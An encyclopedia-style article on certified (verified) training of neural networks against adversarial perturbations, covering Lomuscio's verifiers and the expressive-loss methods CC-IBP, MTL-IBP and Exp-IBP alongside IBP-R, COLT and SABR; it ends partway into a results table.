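# Certified training and expressive losses in the work of Alessio Lomuscio

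## Verifying a neural network, and Lomuscio's part in the field

Certified training is a way of training neural networks so that a separate program, a verifier, can afterwards prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. It draws on machine learning and on formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of systems instead of testing them on samples. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, whose decisions can change when each pixel shifts by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

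Alessio Lomuscio, Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London, became known in this field for building verifiers. He also wrote a paper on training with De Palma, Bunel and three others, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It studies "expressive losses", training objectives that mix simulated attacks with guaranteed bounds. What most others call certified training is called "verified training" in the paper. Both the attacks and the bounds come from verification.

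### Local robustness

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest one. Take an input x whose correct label is y. For any other class i, the logit difference is the score of the correct class minus the score of class i:

z_i(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x)

The classifier is right at x if all these logit differences are positive. It is locally robust at x if they stay positive for every input in a perturbation region around x. In this literature, the region usually contains all inputs whose values each lie within a distance ε, the perturbation radius, of the corresponding value in x. For images, a common choice of ε is 2/255, which is two steps on a pixel's scale of 256 brightness levels. To decide robustness, a verifier must determine whether the smallest logit difference in the region is positive.

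A proof of this kind covers only the neighbourhood of one labelled input. Researchers therefore attempt a proof for each input in a test set. They report verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeds, alongside standard accuracy, which is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly.

A region contains too many inputs to check one by one, and the network's nonlinear units make it hard to check them all at once. The usual unit is the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If it were known which case applied at every ReLU, the network would reduce to a linear function, whose minimum would be easy to find. Often this is known, because a ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the region. But an ambiguous ReLU, whose input may be negative or positive, could be in either case, so n of them allow up to 2^n combinations.

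Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. A procedure that quickly decided the properties of every such network would therefore also quickly solve Boolean satisfiability, a standard example of a hard problem. This makes the robustness question NP-hard, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case, including those that avoid going through all the combinations.

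### Attacks, bounds and splitting

An attack looks for a counterexample. The most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the region, computes how the network's error changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error. If the result falls outside the region, PGD moves it back inside before taking the next step. If the search reaches a point with a negative logit difference, the network is not robust at that input. If it finds nothing, the network may or may not be robust, because a better search might have succeeded. This is a practical worry, because defences that had held up against one attack later broke under stronger or different ones, as De Palma and colleagues recall.

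Incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound on each logit difference that holds across the whole region. If all the bounds are positive, the network is robust there. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be well above it.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of these methods. It passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) illustrates it with the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs range from −1 to 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output and y both lie between 0 and 2. In this example, the limits happen to be exact.

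Two ReLUs that share an input are enough to spoil this. Suppose a network with a single input and two classes has the logit difference

z(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and the perturbation region runs from x = −0.8 to x = 0.8. At most one of the two ReLUs is active at a time, so z(x) is just 1 − |x|. Its minimum is 0.2, at either end of the region, and the network is robust. IBP gives each ReLU the range from 0 to 0.8 and subtracts both maxima:

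1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6

The bound of −0.6 is valid but too loose to prove anything. The input would have to be 0.8 and −0.8 at once to reach it, and plain intervals don't record that the two terms depend on the same x.

Branch-and-bound recovers the lost precision by splitting the problem, here at x = 0. In the right half, x runs from 0 to 0.8, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.8 and ReLU(−x) is zero. IBP now gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.8 − 0 = 0.2. The left half gives the same bound by symmetry. Both bounds are positive and the two halves cover the whole region, so the proof is complete.

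Verifiers for real networks work the same way, but because the input has thousands of values, they usually split on an ambiguous ReLU rather than on the input range, treating the ReLU's negative and positive cases separately. For each subproblem, an incomplete verifier gives a lower bound and an attack gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is positive, the subproblem is solved. If the attack finds a counterexample, the whole search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the subproblem again. With unlimited time, this method always reaches an answer, but in practice each input has a time limit, and many searches reach it before finishing.

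Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. In the toy network, ReLU(x) never rises above the line 0.5x + 0.4 within the region, and ReLU(−x) never rises above −0.5x + 0.4. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 0.8, so z(x) is at least 0.2 without any split. Linear bounds take more computation than intervals, and on deep networks they still leave a gap between the bound and the true value, so the strongest tools combine them with branching. One example is α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in July 2026. In their report on that competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

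They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas a working network computes with rounded numbers, so the two can give different results very close to a decision boundary. Earlier rounds of the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They kept a small allowance for rounding in the outputs, but counterexamples that rely on it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

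### Why the network has to be trained for it

Better verifiers solve only part of the problem, because some networks are far harder to verify than others of the same size. Mao and colleagues used PGD attacks at ε = 2/255 to train a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its standard accuracy was 88.67%, not far below the 91.27% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. Under a strong suite of attacks, it still classified 72.41% of the test images correctly. Its verified accuracy was about 0%, since a branch-and-bound verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten test images.

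Ten images are a small sample for estimating a percentage. A network with a true verified accuracy of 20% would fail on all ten about one time in nine. But every attack-trained network in the comparison failed on all ten, across three datasets and two kinds of attack training. One of them, a classifier of handwritten digits, withstood attack on 98.97% of its test images. A timeout does not disprove robustness, so much of the 72.41% may well be robust, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed.

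What separates such a network from a verifiable one is the quantity that training minimises. A loss is a number that grows as the network's scores for the correct class get worse relative to the others. The usual choice, cross-entropy, depends only on the logit differences:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−z_i)), summed over the wrong classes i

If any logit difference falls, the loss rises. Ideally, training a robust network would minimise the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to use a substitute.

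One candidate is the adversarial loss, the loss at whatever perturbation an attack finds. Since the attack may have missed the worst point, this is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The verified loss goes the other way. It puts the guaranteed lower bounds on the logit differences into the formula in place of their true values, and because the loss rises as the differences fall, the result is an upper bound. Hence

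adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

In the toy network, the worst-case loss is about 0.60, at z = 0.2. An attack that stopped early, at x = 0.5, would give a loss of 0.47. The IBP bound of −0.6 gives a verified loss of 1.04.

Minimising the adversarial loss alone leads to networks like the one above, which are accurate and apparently robust but which the verifier cannot prove robust. Minimising the verified loss pushes the weights towards values that make the bounds positive. Even a verifier that uses little compute can then prove robustness for many inputs, but standard accuracy suffers. Training with tighter bounds has mostly given worse results. De Palma and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both attribute this to the resulting loss, which is harder to optimise. IBP, the loosest method in common use, remains the most effective basis for training. The expressive losses keep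 IBP but mix its loss with the adversarial loss.

### Lomuscio's route from verifiers to training

According to his homepage, Lomuscio completed a doctorate in formal epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, in 1999, then worked on automated verification of multi-agent systems, and began verifying machine-learning models in 2015. He wrote an early paper on neural network verification with Lalit Maganti, whose master's project at Imperial, *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, he supervised. Maganti observed that research on neural networks at the time was mostly about training them or measuring their performance, and that formal verification was "conspicuously absent".

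Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, asked whether a given output can ever occur for some permitted set of inputs. Robustness is a special case: can any input in the perturbation region produce a logit difference of zero or less? They translated the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input a and output b, the encoding needs one such variable, δ, and a large constant M:

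b ≥ 0, b ≥ a, b ≤ a + Mδ, b ≤ M(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces b = a, the active case, and δ = 1 forces b = 0. A standard solver can then search for a solution, and if none exists, the unwanted output is impossible. The answer is exact, but each ReLU adds a yes-or-no variable, so n ReLUs give 2^n combinations, as in the robustness problem. One of their test cases was a small controller that balances a pole on a moving cart.

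Verifying larger networks required better bounds. Lomuscio's group, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL), released two open-source verifiers for them. Venus, as SAIL describes it, still relies on mixed-integer programming but adds bound propagation and splitting. VeriNet, which grew out of Lomuscio's work with Patrick Henriksen, uses symbolic interval propagation. It passes linear expressions in the input through the network, whereas IBP passes only numbers, so terms can cancel as they did in the toy example. VeriNet combines these bounds with refinement and a search for counterexamples. De Palma and colleagues count Henriksen and Lomuscio's 2020 and 2021 papers among those that scaled verification from models with hundreds of neurons to networks the size of VGG16, a sixteen-layer image classifier.

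In the abstract of a talk he gave in March 2025 to AISB, a British society for AI research, Lomuscio argued that testing covers too few cases to assure a system such as computer vision for aircraft, and that verification "can be paired with learning" to create models inherently more robust than those produced by standard methods. His examples came from work with Boeing and included runway detection. He also has a commercial stake in the argument as founder and chief executive of Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spinout that helps companies build and check robust models.

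His own training papers often follow a verifier for the same kind of disturbance. The group's *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* extended VeriNet to bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness across an image. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) then compared IBP with symbolic intervals as the source of bounds for training, in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*. Networks trained with symbolic intervals had up to 31% higher certified robustness and better accuracy. By contrast, when pixels change independently, loose bounds such as IBP's train best. A likely reason for the difference is that a bias field alters many pixels together, and IBP discards this dependence.

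Verification also came before certified training for blur and camera shake. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) expressed the disturbance as an extra linear layer in front of the network, so that existing verifiers could handle it. In 2026 they published a paper on certified training against such perturbations. SAIL's *Publications* lists it alongside a paper by Brückner, Hanspal and Lomuscio on training classifiers to ignore changes of background.

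Other papers extend certified training beyond pixel noise or beyond image classification. *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025) addresses verification and training together for changes to an image's frequency components. Stevinson and Lomuscio applied certified training to asset allocation in 2024 to make returns steadier, and in 2025 Hanspal and Lomuscio applied it to contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples with one another. *Learning Robust XGBoost Ensembles for Regression Tasks* (Sharma, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) deals with ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks. It derives an upper bound on their worst-case loss that is quick enough to compute at every split of a tree, and the resulting models were up to 44% more robust than those of the previous best method at a radius of 0.05. Some of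 the group's robust training carries no guarantees, such as the adversarial training in a 2025 paper by Batten and Lomuscio on lidar, the laser sensors of self-driving cars.

Alessandro De Palma, first author of the paper on expressive losses, did most of the work at Imperial and part of it at Oxford, and had moved to the French institute Inria by the time of publication. Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, M. Pawan Kumar and Robert Stanforth were at Google DeepMind, and Lomuscio was the only author whose listed affiliation was Imperial. The other five had published IBP-R in 2022, a method that combines attacks with a penalty on the verifier's approximation error. Lomuscio was not a co-author of that work, although IBP-R is often linked to him.

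## Training that shrinks the verifier's approximation error

In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues proposed IBP regularization (IBP-R) as a simpler and faster substitute for COLT, which gave the best results against small perturbations at the time. Both methods start from attack training and add something that makes the network easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues had tried this in 2019 with a penalty on ambiguous ReLUs, and reached 45.93% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. COLT raised the figure to 60.5% a year later, but needed a lot of computing time and tuning.

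### COLT trains one layer at a time

Balunovic and Vechev's *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* introduces COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), which uses both a verifier and an adversary during training. The verifier finds a region containing everything the network might compute for a perturbed image, and the adversary searches that region for a point that makes the proof fail.

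COLT begins training with ordinary attacks on the input image. It then freezes the first layer and computes a zonotope, a convex, many-sided shape symmetric about its centre, that contains every output the layer could produce from inputs in the perturbation region. The attack searches the zonotope for the worst point, and the remaining layers learn to classify that point correctly. COLT then freezes the second layer too, and so on through the network.

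The zonotope is an approximation, so some of its points correspond to no real image, and a loose zonotope contains many such points. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) addresses the same problem in a related method. In its experiments, strong attack points were easy to find inside a loose region but lay far from its boundary, so training against them does not guarantee a tighter region. COLT controls the looseness one layer per stage, using separate penalty terms.

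Each stage can have its own penalty weight, training radius and learning rate, and deeper networks need more stages. When De Palma and colleagues timed the original code on a five-layer network, training took about 48 hours, not including verification. Balunovic and Vechev (2020) warn in their code's instructions that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

### The triangle around an ambiguous ReLU

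IBP-R replaces the stages with a single penalty, which comes from the geometry of the verifier's approximation. Suppose a ReLU has input a and output b, and the verifier knows that a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Unless the verifier splits the unit, it has to replace the ReLU's bent graph with a convex region that contains it. The smallest such region is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u):

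b ≥ 0, b ≥ a, b ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

Its base has length −l and its height is u, so

area = ½ · (−l) · u

In the toy network of the previous section, both ReLUs have inputs between −0.8 and 0.8, so each triangle has an area of 0.32. The triangle's top edge is the line 0.5a + 0.4, which gave the exact bound in that section. IBP uses a box instead, as a diagram in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows. For these ReLUs, the box is 1.6 wide and 0.8 high, so its area is 1.28, four times the triangle's.

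A unit whose input never changes sign needs no approximation, so its area is zero. The sum of the areas over all units roughly measures how far the verifier's approximation departs from the network. A smaller sum tends to give tighter bounds.

Adding this total to the training loss trains the network to shrink it. For a unit with l = −0.1 and u = 1.5, raising l by 0.05 halves the triangle's area, whereas lowering u by the same amount reduces it by only about 3%. Training therefore pushes hardest on whichever limit is closer to zero, and if that limit reaches zero, the unit is no longer ambiguous.

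During training, IBP computes l and u with about as much computation as four ordinary passes through the network. Linear bounds would need a number of passes that grows with the number of input values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. But IBP's limits are wider than those the verifier later uses, so the penalty overstates the true areas.

### The full objective

For a training image x, with x_adv the point that the attack finds, IBP-R minimises

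κ · [L(x_adv) + ρ · Σ ½(−l)u] + (1 − κ) · L(x) + λ · Σ|θ|

Here L is the classification loss, the first sum runs over the ambiguous ReLUs, and the θ are the network's weights. The constants ρ and λ set the strength of the two penalties, and κ controls the ramp-up.

The attack searches a larger region than the verifier checks. For a target radius of 2/255, De Palma and colleagues attacked at 4.2/255, 2.1 times the target, and also computed l and u over the larger region. A network that withstands the stronger attack should have some margin at the target radius, which can offset some of the verifier's error. In the toy network, the true minimum is 0.2 and the IBP bound is 0.8 below it. If the true minimum were 0.9, the same error would leave a bound of 0.1, and the proof would succeed without splitting.

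The last term is L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute value of every weight and drives many weights towards zero. This also helps verification, because IBP multiplies the width of each interval by the absolute values of the weights.

Training starts with κ = 0, which leaves only the loss on unperturbed images and the L1 term. Over the first three quarters of training, κ rises steadily to 1 while the attack radius grows from zero to its full value. After that, only the learning rate changes. IBP-R trains all layers together, with one value of ρ for the whole network.

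De Palma and colleagues also tried masking, which drops the area penalty for any image on which the training attack has just succeeded. The penalty is meant to make proofs easier, and an image with a counterexample will probably never have a proof. The mask is somewhat crude because the attack runs on the larger region, so it may find a counterexample at 4/255 and switch off the penalty for an image that is robust at 2/255.

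### The verifier after training

A network trained this way needs a verifier that exploits small triangles. De Palma and colleagues used OVAL, a branch-and-bound framework from the 2021 verification competition, and computed its bounds with β-CROWN.

β-CROWN encloses each ambiguous ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower one is b ≥ s·a, which holds for any slope s from 0 to 1. Every choice of slopes gives a valid lower bound on the logit difference, so β-CROWN can adjust them by gradient steps to push the bound up, and it can stop at any point without losing the guarantee. Once branch-and-bound has fixed the sign of a unit's input, an extra variable, the β of the name, brings this restriction into the bound. Each image had a limit of 1,800 seconds, and the search ended early if it looked likely to run out of time.

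The verifier must also decide which ReLU to split next. A good choice can save thousands of subproblems, but comparing the candidates takes time too. FSB, the leading rule at that time, computes additional bounds before each split, and the number of these computations grows with the depth of the network. De Palma and colleagues proposed a cheaper rule called UPB, for "upper Planet bias" (Planet is another name for the triangle relaxation). In β-CROWN's formula, each ambiguous ReLU can lower the bound by a term of the form

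weight · (−l)·u/(u − l)

The fraction is the height at which the triangle's top edge crosses a = 0, and the weight reflects how strongly the unit's output lowers the logit difference. Splitting the unit removes the term, so UPB picks the unit with the largest term. β-CROWN has already done most of the computation, and scoring all units takes a single backward pass.

This only estimates how much a split will improve the bound. In the toy network, both terms equal 0.4, but the bound of 0.2 is already exact, so no split could improve it.

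De Palma and colleagues compared the rules on an IBP-R network at ε = 2/255, using the first 500 test images except those the network misclassified. UPB averaged 113 seconds per image and timed out on 5.70% of images, while FSB averaged 128 seconds and timed out on 6.22%. The difference in timeouts is about two images, since fewer than 400 remained. UPB's time saving is more convincing, though it shrank to 2.5% at 8/255. An older rule called SR, which uses only estimates that are quick to compute, averaged 216 seconds at 2/255 and timed out on 11.66%.

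For their 2024 paper with Lomuscio, De Palma and colleagues kept OVAL and UPB but not the training method they came with. They also scored units by the area of the triangle instead of the height of its top edge. On the one network where they compared the two scores, verified accuracy was identical.

### Results in 2022

De Palma and colleagues trained COLT and IBP-R three times each on CIFAR-10. They rewrote COLT in the same software as IBP-R, which made it more than four times faster than the original code. The averages were as follows:

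| ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37% | 65.66% | 61.88% | 8.5 hours |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19% | 66.39% | 61.97% | 2.6 hours |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94% | 31.68% | 28.73% | 2.9 hours |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43% | 31.89% | 27.87% | 1.6 hours |
| 8/255 | IBP-R with masking | 52.74% | 32.78% | 27.55% | 1.6 hours |

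At 2/255, the two methods' standard and verified accuracies differ by less than the variation between runs, but IBP-R trains in under a third of the time. The comparison slightly favours IBP-R because its settings were chosen using the test images, a common practice in this field, while COLT used the settings its inventors had published. COLT's verified accuracy of 61.88% is higher than the 60.5% that Balunovic and Vechev had reported. De Palma and colleagues attribute the increase to their stronger verifier, so a difference of about a point between papers may have little to do with training.

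Masking made no clear difference at 2/255. At 8/255, the masked runs had higher standard accuracy and slightly lower verified accuracy, but they also used a smaller attack radius and a heavier penalty, so the mask may not have caused the change.

IBP-R was much less competitive at the larger radius of 8/255. Shi and colleagues had reached 34.42% verified accuracy there in 2021 by training directly on the IBP verified loss, against 27.87% for IBP-R. Their network had 17.2 million parameters, about eight times as many as the IBP-R network, and De Palma and colleagues conjectured that IBP-R would catch up on larger models. At 2/255, the large IBP-trained network had a verified accuracy of only 52.85%, nine points below IBP-R.

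A better verifier could not have closed the gap at 8/255. Verified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, which was 31.89% for IBP-R, so even a perfect verifier would have given a result below 34.42%.

Larger networks later improved IBP-R's results slightly at the small radius, 2/255. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues trained IBP-R on wider networks, and the 2024 paper quotes their result as 80.46% standard and 62.03% verified accuracy. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), De Palma retrained IBP-R on the seven-layer network now commonly used in the field and obtained 79.55% and 60.84%. He left IBP-R out of his new experiments at 8/255 because it had performed much worse than other methods at that radius.

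Tuning ρ cannot remove this weakness. With ρ = 0, the objective reduces to attack training with L1 regularization. Raising ρ makes the triangles smaller but never turns the objective into the verified loss. The area penalty does not depend on whether the bounds on the logit differences are positive, so a network could have no ambiguous ReLUs and still give the wrong answer. In 2022, an attack with a penalty was the better choice at 2/255 and the verified loss was better at 8/255, but tuning IBP-R could not turn one into the other.

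## Losses that mix attacks with guaranteed bounds

In their 2024 paper, De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if adjusting a single number, the over-approximation coefficient α, can take the loss all the way from attack training to IBP training. IBP-R lacks this range.

### The definition and the hypothesis

For a training image x with label y, write L_adv for the adversarial loss and L_ver for the verified loss from IBP bounds. A family of losses L_α, with α between 0 and 1, is expressive if it meets three conditions:

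1. L_adv ≤ L_α ≤ L_ver for every α.
2. L_α changes continuously with α and increases monotonically.
3. L_0 = L_adv and L_1 = L_ver.

The worst-case loss lies in the same range, so for each image some value of α makes L_α equal to the worst-case loss. But that value differs from image to image, and finding it would require knowing the worst-case loss. Training therefore uses one α for the whole dataset. For a given image, L_α may then be above or below the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust.

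The first version of the paper, posted in May 2023, stated outright that expressivity is the key to state-of-the-art performance, because the loss should be able to match the tightness of the verifier used after training. A verifier that can split a problem into thousands of subproblems can verify networks with looser IBP bounds than one that uses IBP alone, so training can put less weight on the verified loss. In the ICLR version, De Palma and colleagues "hypothesize" that expressivity is key and present their experiments as support. They add that a closer approximation of the worst-case loss does not necessarily give a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

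### Three ways to mix

The paper tests the hypothesis with deliberately simple losses. Each needs only an attack point and IBP bounds, and they differ in what they average. Let z_adv be the logit differences at the attack point, z_IBP their IBP lower bounds over the region, and L(z) the cross-entropy loss for logit differences z.

CC-IBP (CC stands for "convex combination") averages the logit differences and then computes the loss:

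L_CC = L((1 − α) · z_adv + α · z_IBP)

MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, computes both losses and averages them:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which is the same as multiplying powers of them:

log L_Exp = (1 − α) · log L_adv + α · log L_ver

L_Exp = L_adv^(1 − α) · L_ver^α

All three losses equal L_adv at α = 0 and L_ver at α = 1. They increase with α between these endpoints because z_IBP ≤ z_adv and L_ver ≥ L_adv.

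The toy network from the first section shows how far they differ. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.598 at the true minimum of 0.2, if the attack finds it, and 1.037 at the IBP bound of −0.6. At α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages 0.2 and −0.6 to get −0.2, and the loss there is 0.798. MTL-IBP takes the midpoint of the two losses, 0.818, and Exp-IBP takes the square root of their product, 0.788. Other values of α give the same order:

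| α | Exp-IBP | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| 0.25 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 0.788 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| 0.75 | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| 1 | 1.037 | 1.037 | 1.037 |

De Palma and colleagues prove that the MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss. It is at least as high as the CC-IBP loss because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit differences, so the loss at an average of two points is at most the average of their losses. It is at least as high as the Exp-IBP loss because the weighted geometric mean of two positive numbers never exceeds their weighted arithmetic mean. Exp-IBP is always lower than CC-IBP with two classes, but the order can reverse with three or more.

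The differences in the table are small because the toy network's two losses are close together. In a deep network that has had little IBP training, they can be very far apart. For an image with a logit difference of 2 at the attack point and an IBP bound of −300, setting α to 0.01 gives a loss of 0.14 with Exp-IBP, 1.33 with CC-IBP and 3.13 with MTL-IBP. The adversarial loss alone would be 0.13, so Exp-IBP is still almost pure attack training at this setting, whereas the IBP term makes up most of the MTL-IBP loss. A value of α that suits one loss may therefore be wrong for another.

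### SABR, which bounds a small box

An earlier method, SABR ("small adversarial bounding regions"), is also expressive, although its formula does not take an average. Müller, Eckert and colleagues introduced it in *Certified Training* (2022). They reasoned that IBP is loose mainly because the region is large, and that a small box in the right place may be enough to estimate the worst-case loss.

SABR first runs a PGD attack and takes the point with the highest loss. It then draws a box of radius τ around that point, where τ is a fixed fraction of ε. If part of the box extends outside the perturbation region, SABR moves the centre inwards until the box fits. It then computes the training loss from IBP bounds for this box alone.

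The fraction τ/ε serves as α. At 0, the box shrinks to the attack point and the loss is the adversarial loss, while at 1 the box is the whole region and the loss is the verified loss. For values in between, De Palma and colleagues' proof relies on each larger box containing every smaller one. Enlarging the input box can only widen the IBP bounds, so the loss cannot decrease. Müller and colleagues had already described SABR as a continuous interpolation between adversarial and certified training.

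In the toy network, the attack point x and ε are both 0.8. With τ/ε = 0.5, the box has a radius of 0.4, so its centre moves to 0.4 and it runs from 0 to 0.8. This is the right half of the branch-and-bound split in the first section. Only one ReLU is active there, IBP is exact, and the loss is 0.598, the true worst case. With τ/ε = 0.75, the box runs from −0.4 to 0.8, the bound drops to −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.798. Here SABR covers half of the region without losing precision, whereas the averaging losses overestimate as soon as α is above zero. In general, SABR does not give a guaranteed bound on the worst-case loss, because a worse point may lie outside the box.

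Small boxes help so much because interval widths compound from layer to layer. Müller and colleagues measured 10- to 100-fold growth in most linear and convolutional layers. ReLU layers shrink the intervals, but less effectively when they are wide. They also proved that if a ReLU's inputs are more often negative than positive, the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width. The ReLU sets a narrow interval below zero to zero, but a wide one may reach above zero and pass on to the next layer. Halving the box can therefore reduce the output width by much more than half.

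### One training step

Training with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP adds little machinery to ordinary attack training. For each batch of images, a training step goes as follows:

1. An attack searches around each image for a point with a high loss.
2. The network computes its logit differences at that point.
3. IBP passes the perturbation region through the same network and returns lower bounds on the logit differences.
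4. The chosen formula combines the two with the fixed α, plus an L1 penalty as in IBP-R.
5. The optimiser computes the gradient of the total and updates the weights.

The gradient passes through the attack point's logits and the IBP bounds, so each update can both raise the network's scores for the correct class and narrow its intervals. For CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, the code for step 4 computes a single weighted average.

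De Palma and colleagues used the seven-layer convolutional network that Shi and colleagues established for IBP training in 2021 and that Müller and colleagues used to test SABR. As in IBP-R, the perturbation radius starts at zero and grows to its full value during a ramp-up phase. Starting at the full radius would make the bounds so loose that the IBP loss would be very large and training would be unstable.

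In most settings the attack takes a single gradient step from a random starting point, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training. A single step finds weaker counterexamples than a PGD search with many steps, so L_adv may be well below the worst-case loss. The IBP term does not depend on the attack, so it still penalises regions that the attack missed.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack instead searches a radius of 4.2/255, the value that IBP-R used, and takes several steps. Strictly speaking, this departs from the definition, because an attack point outside the target region can have a higher loss than the IBP bounds for that region allow. L_adv then exceeds L_ver, and raising α would lower the loss for that image.

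### What was new in the formulas

The original IBP training, from 2018, already combined the verified loss with the loss on unperturbed images to make training more stable. That mixture isn't expressive, because with no weight on the verified loss it becomes ordinary training instead of attack training.

The closest precedent is Fan and Li's *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, which includes a weighted sum of the adversarial and IBP losses, the same formula as MTL-IBP. Fan and Li present it mainly to argue against it, because in their view a weighted sum makes sense only if the two objectives do not compete, and in robust training they usually do. Their own method, AdvIBP, recalculates the weights during training. If the gradients of the two losses broadly agree, it moves the network in a direction between them. If they conflict, it择 follows one gradient, chosen according to the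 strength of the current attack, and removes the part that would increase the other loss.

The baseline was the plain sum of the two losses, with both weights fixed at 1. This is twice the MTL-IBP loss at α = 0.5, and Fan and Li tried no other ratio. AdvIBP reduced the baseline's IBP-verified error by 9.1% to 31.9%, which seemed to confirm Fan and Li's objection.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues report a verified accuracy under IBP of 26.22% for the baseline, against 34.61% for MTL-IBP in their own experiments. Even AdvIBP had reached only 33.43%. The baseline and MTL-IBP use the same formula, so most of the eight-point gain probably comes from how the networks were trained. Fan and Li used older architectures and worked before Shi and colleagues improved the initialisation for IBP training. The 2024 paper added a freely adjustable α to the formula, which matters far more at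 the smaller radius, where the best values are far from 0.5.

### Choosing α

De Palma and colleagues set α separately for each dataset and radius. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, they used 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even 0.01 can have a large effect, because IBP bounds on a deep network can be so low that one per cent of them outweighs the attack's logit differences, as in the example with the bound of −300.

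Standard accuracy falls as α rises, because more of the training goes into narrowing intervals. The effect on verified accuracy depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues showed this for SABR by training CIFAR-10 networks with box sizes from 1.25% to 100% of the full radius, then checking each network with IBP, with a verifier based on linear bounds, and with branch-and-bound. For networks trained on the full region, all three verified nearly the same share of images. As the boxes shrank, the share that IBP could verify dropped quickly. The share verified by branch-and-bound rose at first, because the networks had become more accurate, and fell only when the boxes were so small that the networks became too hard to verify. De Palma and colleagues found a similar peak for their own losses, with the best α under branch-and-bound lying between the two extremes.

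The number of ambiguous ReLUs helps explain the peak. At 2/255, Müller and colleagues counted 1.18% of units as ambiguous in an IBP-trained network, 3.67% in a SABR network and 65.5% in an attack-trained one. Branch-and-bound can handle the number in the SABR network but not the number in the attack-trained one. On ordinary images, the SABR network had about as many active units as the attack-trained network, 35.9% against 36.5%, while IBP training cut the share to 26.2%. Inactive units output zero and contribute nothing to the classification, so IBP training makes the network easier to verify but reduces its capacity.

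The larger radius favours a higher α. The regions at 8/255 are four times as wide in every pixel value as those at 2/255, and the output intervals grow by more than a factor of four. More units become ambiguous, and branch-and-bound runs out of time unless training has made the IBP bounds fairly tight.

### Does the loss need to match the worst case?

A principle for choosing α would remove the need to tune it by trial and error. Robust training aims to minimise the worst-case loss, so one candidate is to choose the α whose loss comes closest to the worst-case loss. Müller and colleagues had explained SABR along these lines. They described the core challenge of certified training as combining a precise approximation of the worst-case loss with a problem that an optimiser can solve.

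De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They approximated the worst-case loss by running branch-and-bound on each logit difference for a limited time and putting the best lower bounds it found into the cross-entropy formula. The result is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but usually much tighter than the IBP bound. In the toy network, a single split would lower the bound from 1.037 to the exact value of 0.598.

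They then compared two ways of choosing α on validation images. One takes the α whose training loss comes closest to the branch-and-bound loss. The other ignores the fit and takes the α with the lowest sum of the standard loss and the branch-and-bound loss. For CC-IBP at 2/255, the test results were:

| α chosen for | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
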